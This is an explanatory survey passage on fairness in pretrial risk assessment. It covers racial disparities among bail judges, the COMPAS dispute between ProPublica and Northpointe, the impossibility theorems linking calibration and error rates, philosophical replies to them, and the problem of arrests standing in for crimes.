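The main weakness is the extrapolation to a judge who releases everyone, since no such judge exists. But only a large error would change the conclusion. If the white misconduct rate is right, the Black rate would have to be 51.6 percent for the disparate impact to disappear, which is 17 points above the white rate instead of the estimated 9. The results were also similar when Arnold and colleagues counted only missed court dates, which matters because New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. When the effects of individual judges could change over time,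 the estimates stayed similar but became much less precise, and some were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Adding charges and criminal history as controls reduced the estimate from 4.2 to 3.5 points. Some of the disparate impact therefore came from how judges used those facts, which an ordinary regression would have treated as a legitimate explanation. *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact* offers another solution, risk-adjusted regression, which uses all the available information to estimate each person's risk, then compares decisions about people with similar estimated risk. Unlike the New York method, it depends on how well the recorded information predicts the outcome.

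To find out why the disparity existed, Arnold and colleagues had to model the judges' decisions. They estimated that about 65 percent of marginal white defendants and 58 percent of marginal Black defendants would miss court or have a new arrest. The 7.4-point gap suggests racial bias in the sense of the outcome test, but with a standard error of 3.8 points, it is barely distinguishable from zero. Judges also seemed to have less reliable information about Black defendants. That helped Black defendants on average, because a judge with less reliable information about individuals relies more on the group's average risk, which was low enough for release. But Black defendants' higher average risk pushed judges toward detaining them, including those who would have appeared in court and had no new arrest. An outcome test can't detect this last effect, because it can occur even when a judge applies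 the same risk limit to everyone.

An estimated 87 percent of judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who would behave the same way. The disparity varied a good deal from judge to judge and was fairly stable over time. In a simulation, setting release quotas for the fifth of judges with the largest estimated disparities reduced the citywide disparate impact by 36 percent. Choosing judges by their unadjusted racial gaps worked about as well, reducing it by 45 percent. But simulated quotas that removed the unadjusted gap for every judge overcorrected, leaving white defendants slightly less likely to be released than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

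More recent work extends this research beyond bail. Papers from 2026 that cite *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* include Jason Baron and colleagues' study of racial disparity in foster care placement and *The lifecycle of judicial bias* by Omry Yoresh and Weijian Zou.

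## The dispute over COMPAS and the incompatible definitions of fairness

The dispute over COMPAS began in 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. ProPublica and Northpointe reached different answers because they compared different groups of people, as studies of bail judges also do. Both could cite the same table of counts, and within a year several researchers had proved that no realistic instrument could have met both sides' definitions of fairness in Broward County.

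### One table, read two ways

The table covers the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file. As before, "high risk" includes medium scores.

| | High risk, new arrest | High risk, no new arrest | Low risk, new arrest | Low risk, no new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,369 | 805 | 532 | 990 | 3,696 |
| White defendants | 505 | 349 | 461 | 1,139 | 2,454 |

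ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they had a new arrest, then compared their risk labels. Among those with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had a high-risk label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did have a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk label.

In Northpointe's reply, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan measured how often a given risk label proved correct. A judge who sees a high-risk label doesn't yet know the outcome, so this is the figure the judge can use. A summary on the company's website, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias.

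| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| New arrests among people labeled low risk | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

The first two rows support ProPublica's case and the other three support Northpointe's. Northpointe also argued that COMPAS ranks people about equally well in both groups, and ProPublica's own analysis supports this. The score bands put two people with different outcomes in the right order about 62 percent of the time for either race.

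Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as high risk. Counting only scores of 8 to 10 lowers the rate to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. That halves the gap in percentage points, but among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants are then three times as likely as white defendants to be labeled high risk, instead of twice as likely.

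ProPublica also had a weaker argument. It calculated likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate, and got 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the reverse, 59 percent against 63. A likelihood ratio measures how far a label should move an estimate from the group's base rate:

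odds of a new arrest given the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio.

For Black defendants, the odds are 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, a probability of 63 percent. For white defendants, they are 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, or 59 percent. The label raises the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds start lower.

The score for violent recidivism had a similar pattern. Among people with no new violent offense, 38 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants were labeled high-risk. Among all defendants labeled high-risk, only 21 percent of Black defendants and 17 percent of white defendants had a new violent offense on record.

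### Why unequal base rates force unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by a simple equation. It follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of true positives is the number of people with a new arrest times the share of them that the instrument catches:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

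The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes how many false positives come with those true positives. If 60 percent of high-risk labels are right, there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 right ones. In general,

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who had no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The Broward counts fit, as they must.

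| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants (base rate 51.4%) | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants (base rate 39.4%) | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

Suppose Northpointe had built an instrument with a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent for both races, which are close to the actual figures for all defendants. The last two factors multiply to 0.4 in each group, so the false positive rate is 1.059 × 0.4 = 42 percent for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.4 = 26 percent for white defendants. Other values shared by both races would change the two rates but not their ratio, which stays at 1.059 / 0.649 = 1.63. The rates can be equal only if the instrument's high-risk labels are never wrong, because then both rates are zero.

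The actual ratio in Broward was larger, at 1.91. Among defendants who were later arrested again, COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants multiplies the ratio by 0.85. Unequal base rates therefore guarantee some gap in the errors, but they alone don't determine its size. The faults in ProPublica's file don't affect the argument, since the base rates remain about as far apart after Barenstein's correction.

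### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation needs a cutoff between high and low risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for instruments that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent have the event.
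- Balance for the negative class: people without the event have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the event have the same average score in both groups.

This kind of calibration is stricter than Chouldechova's version, which requires only that each score have the same event rate in both groups. The two balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores with more than two values. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an instrument can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly.

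The proof is short. Consider everyone in one group with a score of 30 percent. If the score is calibrated, 30 percent of them have the event, so their scores add up to the number of events among them. The same is true at every other score, so all the scores in the group add up to its total number of events. Let x be the average score of people without the event and y the average score of people with it. Then, per person,

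(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But if the base rates differ, so does p / (1 − p), and the equation can't hold for both groups unless 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone with the event has a score of 100 percent and everyone else has a score of zero.

If people with a new arrest have an average score of 70 percent in both groups, then under calibration and Broward's base rates, the average score for people with no new arrest must be 32 percent if they are Black and 19 percent if they are white.

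When base rates are equal, an instrument can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that score would not help a judge. More useful scores may still fail the balance conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that an instrument can almost meet all three conditions only if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. The result holds for scores that use race or involve chance, and for probabilities that a human judge assigns. Northpointe had already observed in its reply that error rates are hard to equalize when base rates differ a lot. Richard Berk and four colleagues reviewed a wider set of measures in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) and concluded that different base rates are the main obstacle in practice.

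### What partial compromises cost

An instrument can still equalize two of the three measures, and Chouldechova lists the three ways to do so. The table shows what each would require in Broward if the figures for white defendants stayed the same, with a positive predictive value of 59 percent, a false positive rate of 23 percent and a false negative rate of 48 percent.

| Equalized | What changes for Black defendants | Accuracy for Black defendants (now 64%) |
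|---|---|---|
| Predictive value and false positive rate | False negative rate rises from 28% to 68% | 54% |
| Predictive value and false negative rate | False positive rate falls only to 38% | 57% |
| Both error rates | Predictive value rises from 63% to 70% | 64% |

The first two options deliberately make the predictions for Black defendants worse. Chouldechova thinks the last option may be preferable in at least some cases. Using different cutoffs for the two races can approximate it, although how closely depends on how well the scores separate people who will be rearrested from those who won't. It would also strengthen Northpointe's complaint, because a high-risk label would then mean a 70 percent chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and 59 percent for a white one.

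In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published a general method for making both error rates match across groups. It adjusts an existing instrument's decisions, partly at random. The method doesn't require calibration, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

Other researchers have looked for a weaker condition to replace calibration. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes one called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Nielsen and Stewart argue that it keeps some useful properties of calibration that other weakened versions lose. But an instrument that equalized its error rates this way would still not be calibrated, so a judge couldn't interpret the same score the same way for both groups.

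### Error rates as a measure of harm

The case for equal error rates rests on what happens to people after they get a label. Chouldechova models a court that gives everyone with a high-risk label a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who will have no new arrest, the average difference between the races is

(long penalty − short penalty) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

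If a high-risk label meant 30 days in jail and a low-risk label meant none, Black defendants with no later arrest would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, compared with 7 days for white defendants with no later arrest. This gap would remain even with calibrated scores. Among defendants who were arrested again, Black defendants would also serve about six days more than white defendants, because COMPAS labeled a larger share of them high-risk.

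Longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that it persisted among people with few prior offenses, including those charged only with a misdemeanor. Before any adjustment, the odds of a high-risk label were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants with no new arrest as for white defendants with none. Controlling for age, sex, prior offenses and the level of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7. The questionnaire answers missing from the file could explain some of the remaining difference.

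The legal scholar Deborah Hellman looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate within each group. In Broward, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The instrument appears to err toward caution with Black defendants and toward leniency with white ones. Hellman treats such a difference as possible evidence of unfairness but does not claim that every fair instrument must avoid it.

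Comparing false positive rates calls for caution because each rate depends on who else is in the group. If Broward police had booked another 500 Black defendants who all got low scores and had no later arrest, the Black false positive rate would have been 35 percent instead of 45, although nobody already in the file would have been treated differently. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates altogether as a measure of fairness. He points out that describing the theorem as a tradeoff between two kinds of fairness assumes that both measures capture something important, an assumption he thinks philosophers had not examined.

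### Calibration and a single threshold

Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp defended COMPAS in 2016 on the ground that it was calibrated, which they had tested with regressions. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues also found it to be calibrated in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Among people with a score of 7, for example, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. The match is only approximate, and when ProPublica grouped the scores into three bands, Black defendants were arrested again somewhat more often in each band.

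Corbett-Davies and colleagues then asked what a court should do with calibrated scores. In their model, detaining someone prevents a violent crime with probability r, the person's risk, and does as much harm as c violent crimes. The net benefit is r − c, so the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk is at least c. If it thinks preventing one violent crime justifies detaining five people, the threshold is 20 percent. The same threshold applies to everyone because race doesn't appear in the calculation.

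They proved that a court that also wants equal detention rates, or equal false positive rates, does best with a separate threshold for each race, except in the unlikely case that a single threshold satisfies the constraint. If the number of people in jail stays fixed, moving the thresholds apart means releasing some higher-risk defendants and detaining lower-risk ones instead. For example, releasing someone with a 40 percent risk to detain someone with a 20 percent risk adds 0.2 expected crimes.

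To estimate the size of this effect, they trained their own model on data from 3,377 Broward defendants, leaving out race. They had each rule detain 30 percent of the defendants and compared it with a single threshold.

| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
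| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no new violent offense, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. An unbiased threshold can easily produce such gaps because of infra-marginality, which also makes simple tests of bail judges misleading.

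The estimates of extra crime are less reliable than the theorem behind them. The sample is exactly the same size as the group of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression on violent recidivism, so it very likely has the same excess of recidivists. The outcome also covers two years, much longer than most pretrial detention would last. The figures therefore show that the tradeoff can be substantial, but they don't estimate how much crime a fairness rule for bail would have caused in Broward.

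Corbett-Davies and colleagues also raise a legal problem with separate thresholds, under which a court could release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk. American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to such a rule.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't think calibration is enough to rule out discrimination, however. Suppose that 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. An official who wants to protect white defendants sorts Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores every white defendant's record and gives them all a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Banks did something similar when they refused loans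 to whole neighborhoods without looking at individual applicants. They found no evidence that anyone had built a risk score this way on purpose, but carelessness could have the same effect, and someone has to inspect the instrument to find out whether it does.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks the theorem shouldn't worry anyone much, because most of the conflicting criteria aren't requirements of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) supports this with a thought experiment. Everyone receives a coin at random, then goes to one of two rooms at random. Each coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 percent.

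The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and predicts as well as anyone could, so it's hard to see how it could be unfair to the people in either room. Hedden then picks coins for 20 people in each room and assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
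| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

Of the eleven fairness criteria Hedden considers, the algorithm in his example satisfies only calibration within groups. It violates the other ten even though the base rates are equal. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, none of those ten can be necessary for fairness.

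This argument doesn't fully support Northpointe either. Two of the measures the company relied on, equal positive predictive values and equal accuracy, are among the ten criteria that fail. The claim by Flores and colleagues that the scores were calibrated is the only original defense of COMPAS that concerns the surviving criterion.

Hedden grants that a violation of the other criteria may still be evidence that something is wrong, such as a score that relies on a proxy for race. He also grants that calibration may not be sufficient for fairness. He does not prove that it is necessary, only that his example does not rule it out, and he finds it intuitively appealing because without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups.

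### Replies to Hedden

In *People are not coins* (summarized in Hertweck 2023), Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argue that predictions about people and predictions about coins are morally different and need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that the cases differ, since race affects people's lives and the facts that a risk score uses, while a room has no effect on a coin. But he had already argued that a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require it. That seems logically right, but it leaves open whether equal error rates matter in a place like Broward County, where nobody can read a defendant's true risk off a label.

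More recently, Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the one criterion that Hedden doesn't reject. Hu argues that calibration doesn't make a score "mean the same thing" for individuals, contrary to what Hedden and many others suggest. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. This raises what philosophers call the reference class problem, the question of which group's rate gives the probability for a particular person.

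ProPublica estimated that 47.5 percent of women in COMPAS's high-risk band were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. (Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.) So the scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. A judge who knows only that a high score is about equally reliable for Black and white defendants can't tell what it indicates about a particular Black woman.

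Checking calibration in more groups helps, but Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group of the people an imperfect predictor got wrong. She concludes that calibration within a few chosen groups can't guarantee individuals the consistent treatment its defenders describe. She makes the same objection to other group measures, including error rates, so her argument doesn't favor ProPublica. Checking calibration by race can still reveal a serious fault in a score, but passing the check doesn't certify that the score is fair.

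Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of traits like race. For bail, the choice of fairness measure then depends on what justifies detention. If detention is justified only for people who would actually commit a crime, then those who wouldn't should be equally likely to go free whatever their race, which means equal false positive rates. If a high risk on the available evidence is enough, then people with the same risk should be treated alike, which points toward calibration and a single threshold. The theorem shows that a court usually can't have both, and choosing between them requires a view about when the state may jail someone for a crime they might commit.

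### What the theorem leaves open

Kleinberg and colleagues take the outcomes in the data as given, so their theorem can't show whether Black and white defendants in Broward actually committed new crimes at different rates. Chouldechova warns that the data record new arrests and that police never identify many offenders, so label bias could distort every measure in the dispute.

The theorem also doesn't determine what should follow from a high score. Chouldechova's calculation of harm assumes that a high score leads to a penalty. Federal probation officers use a different instrument, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, partly to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. In that setting, someone wrongly labeled high risk may receive services he didn't need, and people wrongly labeled low risk may have more reason to complain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervising risky defendants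 in the community instead of jailing them, which would make every mistaken label less harmful. They also note that detention does more damage in some cases, for example when the defendant is the only person looking after her children.

Equal error rates wouldn't answer every objection to detention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than someone else, from noncomparative ones. A defendant jailed on a weak prediction has a noncomparative complaint, even if the court makes the same mistake equally often with every group.

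Hedden compares the choice to one a city faces when a congestion charge reduces traffic but falls hardest on poorer drivers. The city could exempt them, or it could keep charging them and cut their income tax. He argues that the best remedy for an unjust result may likewise be to change how courts act on a score, or the social conditions that produced the difference in risk, rather than the prediction itself.

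## Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute counted a new arrest as a new crime. But most crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest the wrong person. If these errors are more common for one group than for another, the data have label bias, and the fairness measures calculated from them can be wrong in either direction.

### From an offense to a row of data

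An offense is recorded as a 1 in a column like two_year_recid only after several steps, and race can affect each of them. The first step is usually a report to the police. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite survey estimates that victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black, and most violence is between people of the same race, so police probably learn of a larger share of Black offenders than of other offenders.

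Few people report drug sales, so police find them mainly where they patrol. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) cites research showing that police concentrate patrols and stops in a few neighborhoods, often with disproportionately many non-white and low-income residents. To make an arrest, police also have to identify a suspect, which often depends on whether witnesses will talk to them.

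After an arrest, an officer chooses the booking charge. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) describes this choice as having almost no oversight in San Francisco. It also cites a study of the city's public defender cases in which police booked people of color on more serious charges. If a dataset counts only felonies or violent offenses as recidivism, the booking charge can determine who is labeled a recidivist.

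Finally, whoever builds the dataset may match a new arrest to the wrong person, as ProPublica sometimes did. If members of one group more often share a name and birthday with someone else, they will also more often have a stranger's arrest on their record.

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in each group commit a new offense. Police arrest 75 percent of the offenders in group A and 50 percent of those in group B. The records then show 300 recidivists in A and 200 in B, so the recorded base rates are 30 and 20 percent, although the true rate is 40 percent in both.

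Two hypothetical classifiers both flag 60 percent of the offenders in each group as high risk, whether or not police caught them. They differ only in how many non-offenders they flag. Classifier R's error rates are equal across groups when measured against the records, while classifier O's are equal when measured against actual offenses.

| | R, group A | R, group B | O, group A | O, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
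| Flagged, of offenders with an arrest | 180 of 300 | 120 of 200 | 180 of 300 | 120 of 200 |
| Flagged, of offenders without an arrest | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Flagged, of people with no offense | 80 of 600 | 40 of 600 | 60 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| False positive rate in the records | 20% | 20% | 17% | 23% |
| True false positive rate | 13% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value in the records | 56% | 43% | 60% | 40% |
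| True positive predictive value | 75% | 86% | 80% | 80% |

The false negative rate is 40 percent in every column. R flags innocent members of group A twice as often as innocent members of group B, but a researcher who has only the records would conclude that its error rates are equal. O has the same error rates in both groups, but in the records its flags look much less reliable for group B. A researcher who tried to fix this would flag fewer people in group B, where police already miss more offenders.

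Calibration has the same problem. If an offender's chance of arrest depends only on the group, then

P(offense | score, group) = P(arrest | score, group) ÷ P(arrest | offense, group).

A score that means a 30 percent chance of a new arrest in both groups therefore means a 40 percent chance of a new offense in group A and a 60 percent chance in group B.

Chiappa and Isaac point out that a model that predicted the records perfectly would have equal error rates and perfect calibration, yet would reproduce any unfairness in how police made the arrests. They conclude that neither criterion suits the COMPAS data, so the conflict between the two doesn't matter. This conclusion depends on how much of the recorded racial difference comes from policing, which they don't measure.

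### How much error would change the COMPAS findings

Nobody knows how many people in Broward County committed a new offense without being arrested. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how many of these "hidden recidivists" would be needed to change the conclusions about COMPAS. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that all the hidden recidivists were white. One can also think of the number they calculated as the hidden recidivism among white defendants beyond whatever exists among Black defendants.

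Let α be the hidden recidivists' share of all white defendants. If α is 12 percent, white and Black defendants reoffend at the same rate. Since unequal base rates force unequal errors, one might expect equal base rates to remove the gaps. But with N white defendants, their true false positive rate must satisfy

(FP − αN) / (FP + TN − αN) ≤ true rate ≤ FP / (FP + TN − αN).

The false positive rate for white defendants is lowest if COMPAS labeled every hidden recidivist (someone who reoffended but was not arrested) high risk, and highest if it labeled none of them high risk. With the Broward counts, the rate falls between 5 and 29 percent, well below the 45 percent for Black defendants. A similar calculation puts the false negative rate for white defendants between 37 and 60 percent, above the 28 percent for Black defendants.

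White defendants who reoffended without being arrested can't narrow the racial gaps in both false positive and false negative rates, however many there are. Counting them as recidivists raises the white false positive rate only if COMPAS labeled fewer than 23 percent of them high risk, and lowers the white false negative rate only if it labeled more than 52 percent of them high risk. If COMPAS labeled them high risk as often as it did known white recidivists, an α of 12 percent would widen the gap in false positive rates from 21 to more than 28 points.

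ProPublica's finding therefore holds despite this kind of error, but the evidence that COMPAS is calibrated is fragile. In a chi-squared test, Fogliato and colleagues found no significant racial difference in new arrests among people with the same score. Just 20 hidden white recidivists, all with a score of 8, would make the difference significant. If no more than a tenth of the white recidivists at any score could be hidden, it would take 30 hidden recidivists. In a separate test based on logistic regression, an α of 4 percent could be enough to reject calibration, and 7 percent would be enough however the hidden recidivists were spread across the scores. In Broward, 7 percent is about 170 people, or 15 percent of all white recidivists.

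A statistically significant difference can be small, so 20 people could reverse the test result without changing much for a judge. ProPublica's cutoff error involves far more people, because it wrongly kept 998 recidivists in the file. Northpointe's claim that COMPAS ranks people equally well in both groups is also uncertain. The AUROC was about 0.69 for both, but the 95 percent confidence interval for white defendants ran from 0.63 to 0.76.

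Recidivists who avoid arrest could also explain an apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2006. When they tested it on 55,031 people whose records they had set aside, it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. But the tool would pass the chi-squared test if 1,001 white recidivists, 6.9 percent of the total, had avoided arrest. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the records would introduce a bias.

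*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduced the COMPAS bounds with a general computational method and tested models trained on other benchmark datasets. It warns that this kind of analysis can give a false sense of security if its assumptions are unrealistic. For COMPAS, the most important assumption is that the hidden recidivists are disproportionately white, and the evidence for that varies by offense.

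### Drug, property and violent offenses

The evidence of label bias is strongest for drug offenses. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. People may not report their own drug use or sales honestly, but honesty would have to differ greatly between the two groups to explain that gap.

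Racial bias is harder to detect in arrests for property offenses. The victim of a burglary usually doesn't see the burglar, so neither victim surveys nor police reports can show whether burglars who were never caught differ in race from those who were arrested.

For violent offenses, the victim has usually seen the offender. Fogliato and colleagues (2021) used the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), in which police agencies record incidents they know about, including those without an arrest. They selected incidents from 2007 to 2016 in 16 states that had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

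| Offense | Incidents | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

For every offense, white offenders were more likely to be arrested, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in Nashville. Within each city, Black and white offenders were arrested at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rates differed by 20 points.

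Across the 16 states, police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute to the pattern. NIBRS has too little information on cooperation or police effort to separate these explanations.

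Fogliato and colleagues also used regressions to compare similar incidents. White offenders had about 27 percent higher odds of arrest than Black offenders for robbery, and 3 to 4 percent higher odds for assault. But these estimates changed with the mix of cases, and for some offenses the gap shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers therefore warn against treating any single number as the effect of race on arrest.

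The study is also limited to crimes that police knew about. Its "white" group includes most Hispanic people, and Florida isn't one of the 16 states. Still, it weakens the assumption about COMPAS. Drug arrests probably overstate Black defendants' offending relative to white defendants', while assault arrests may understate it. ProPublica's general recidivism column combines both kinds of arrest, so the file can't show which error is larger or which group the overall bias favors.

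### The case for using arrests for serious violence

Some researchers accept that arrests are a poor measure of drug crime but defend them as a measure of serious violence. Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest in these cases, and the racial makeup of the people they arrest roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared FBI arrest data with a survey of about 151,000 households. The comparison covers rape, robbery and aggravated assault, though the survey data also include other sexual assaults.

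| | Offenders described by victims | Offenders in incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| Hispanic | 15.5% | 12.0% | 21.4% |

None of the differences for white or Black people are statistically significant. Hispanic people made up a significantly larger share of arrests than of offenders, but victims sometimes couldn't tell whether an offender was Hispanic, which may explain part of the gap.

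There is good evidence that racial bias in arrests does not explain most of the Black share of arrests for serious violence. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, argues that arrest data describe how police treat different groups rather than fixed traits of individuals. That seems right for drug arrests but too strong for robbery.

However, matching national shares don't mean every offender has the same chance of arrest. A tool trained on data from all of Tennessee would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis, because police there make fewer arrests. It would also underestimate the risk of people who commit rape, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Besides, the outcomes most fairness papers use, including the usual COMPAS column and probably the Bail graph's label, aren't limited to serious violence.

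A court may well have no better measure than arrests. Convictions leave out more crimes and add the effects of plea bargaining. Surveys that ask people about their own offenses don't depend on police records, but Fogliato and colleagues note that they mainly cover young people in a few places. Researchers can't use NIBRS to correct arrest data either, because it doesn't identify offenders, which makes it impossible to follow one person over time. Arrests for serious violence may therefore be the best available outcome, if researchers report how much hidden offending it would take to change their results.

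### Prior arrests and booking charges

The same errors affect a model's inputs. Two people might live in different neighborhoods and each have committed four offenses. If police make an arrest for 75 percent of offenses in the first person's neighborhood and 50 percent in the second's, the first person will have three prior arrests on average and the second will have two. A model that counts prior arrests will give the first person a higher score. Later data will seem to confirm that score, because the same difference in policing affects new arrests.

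*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Mayson on her time as a public defender in New Orleans. By her account, police there arrested Black men so often for trivial things that three arrests on a Black man's record meant little, while three on a white man's suggested something serious. This is one lawyer's impression, but it shows how the same number of arrests can mean different things for different people. A researcher also has to decide whether to count old convictions for conduct that is no longer a crime.

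Booking charges can affect pretrial recommendations even when they don't end in a conviction. Lum and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, using 1,916 records from San Francisco in 2016 and 2017. Under the city's rules, a booking charge such as robbery automatically led to "Release Not Recommended", and some less serious charges raised the recommended supervision by one level. When Lum and colleagues recalculated the recommendations using only charges that ended in a conviction, the share of automatic exclusions fell from 29 to 9 percent. In 27 percent of cases, the original recommendation had been stricter because of charges that didn't lead to a conviction.

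Automatic exclusions based on such charges were more common for Black defendants (24.5 percent) than for everyone else (18.1 percent). But the exclusions made the final recommendation stricter about equally often in both groups, because more Black defendants already had one of the two strictest recommendations. Conviction is an imperfect standard too, because some guilty people have their charges dropped and pretrial detention can push innocent people to plead guilty.

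### Race as officials record it

The race column often records an official's impression rather than a person's own answer. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, linked justice records from 2000 to 2019 to Census Bureau data, in which most people or their families had reported their race. The recorded race differed between the two sources for 17 percent of defendants and 10 percent of prisoners. Courts usually copy race from the police report, while prisons more often ask people on arrival. Agencies rarely correct mistakes, partly because corrections are legally or bureaucratically difficult.

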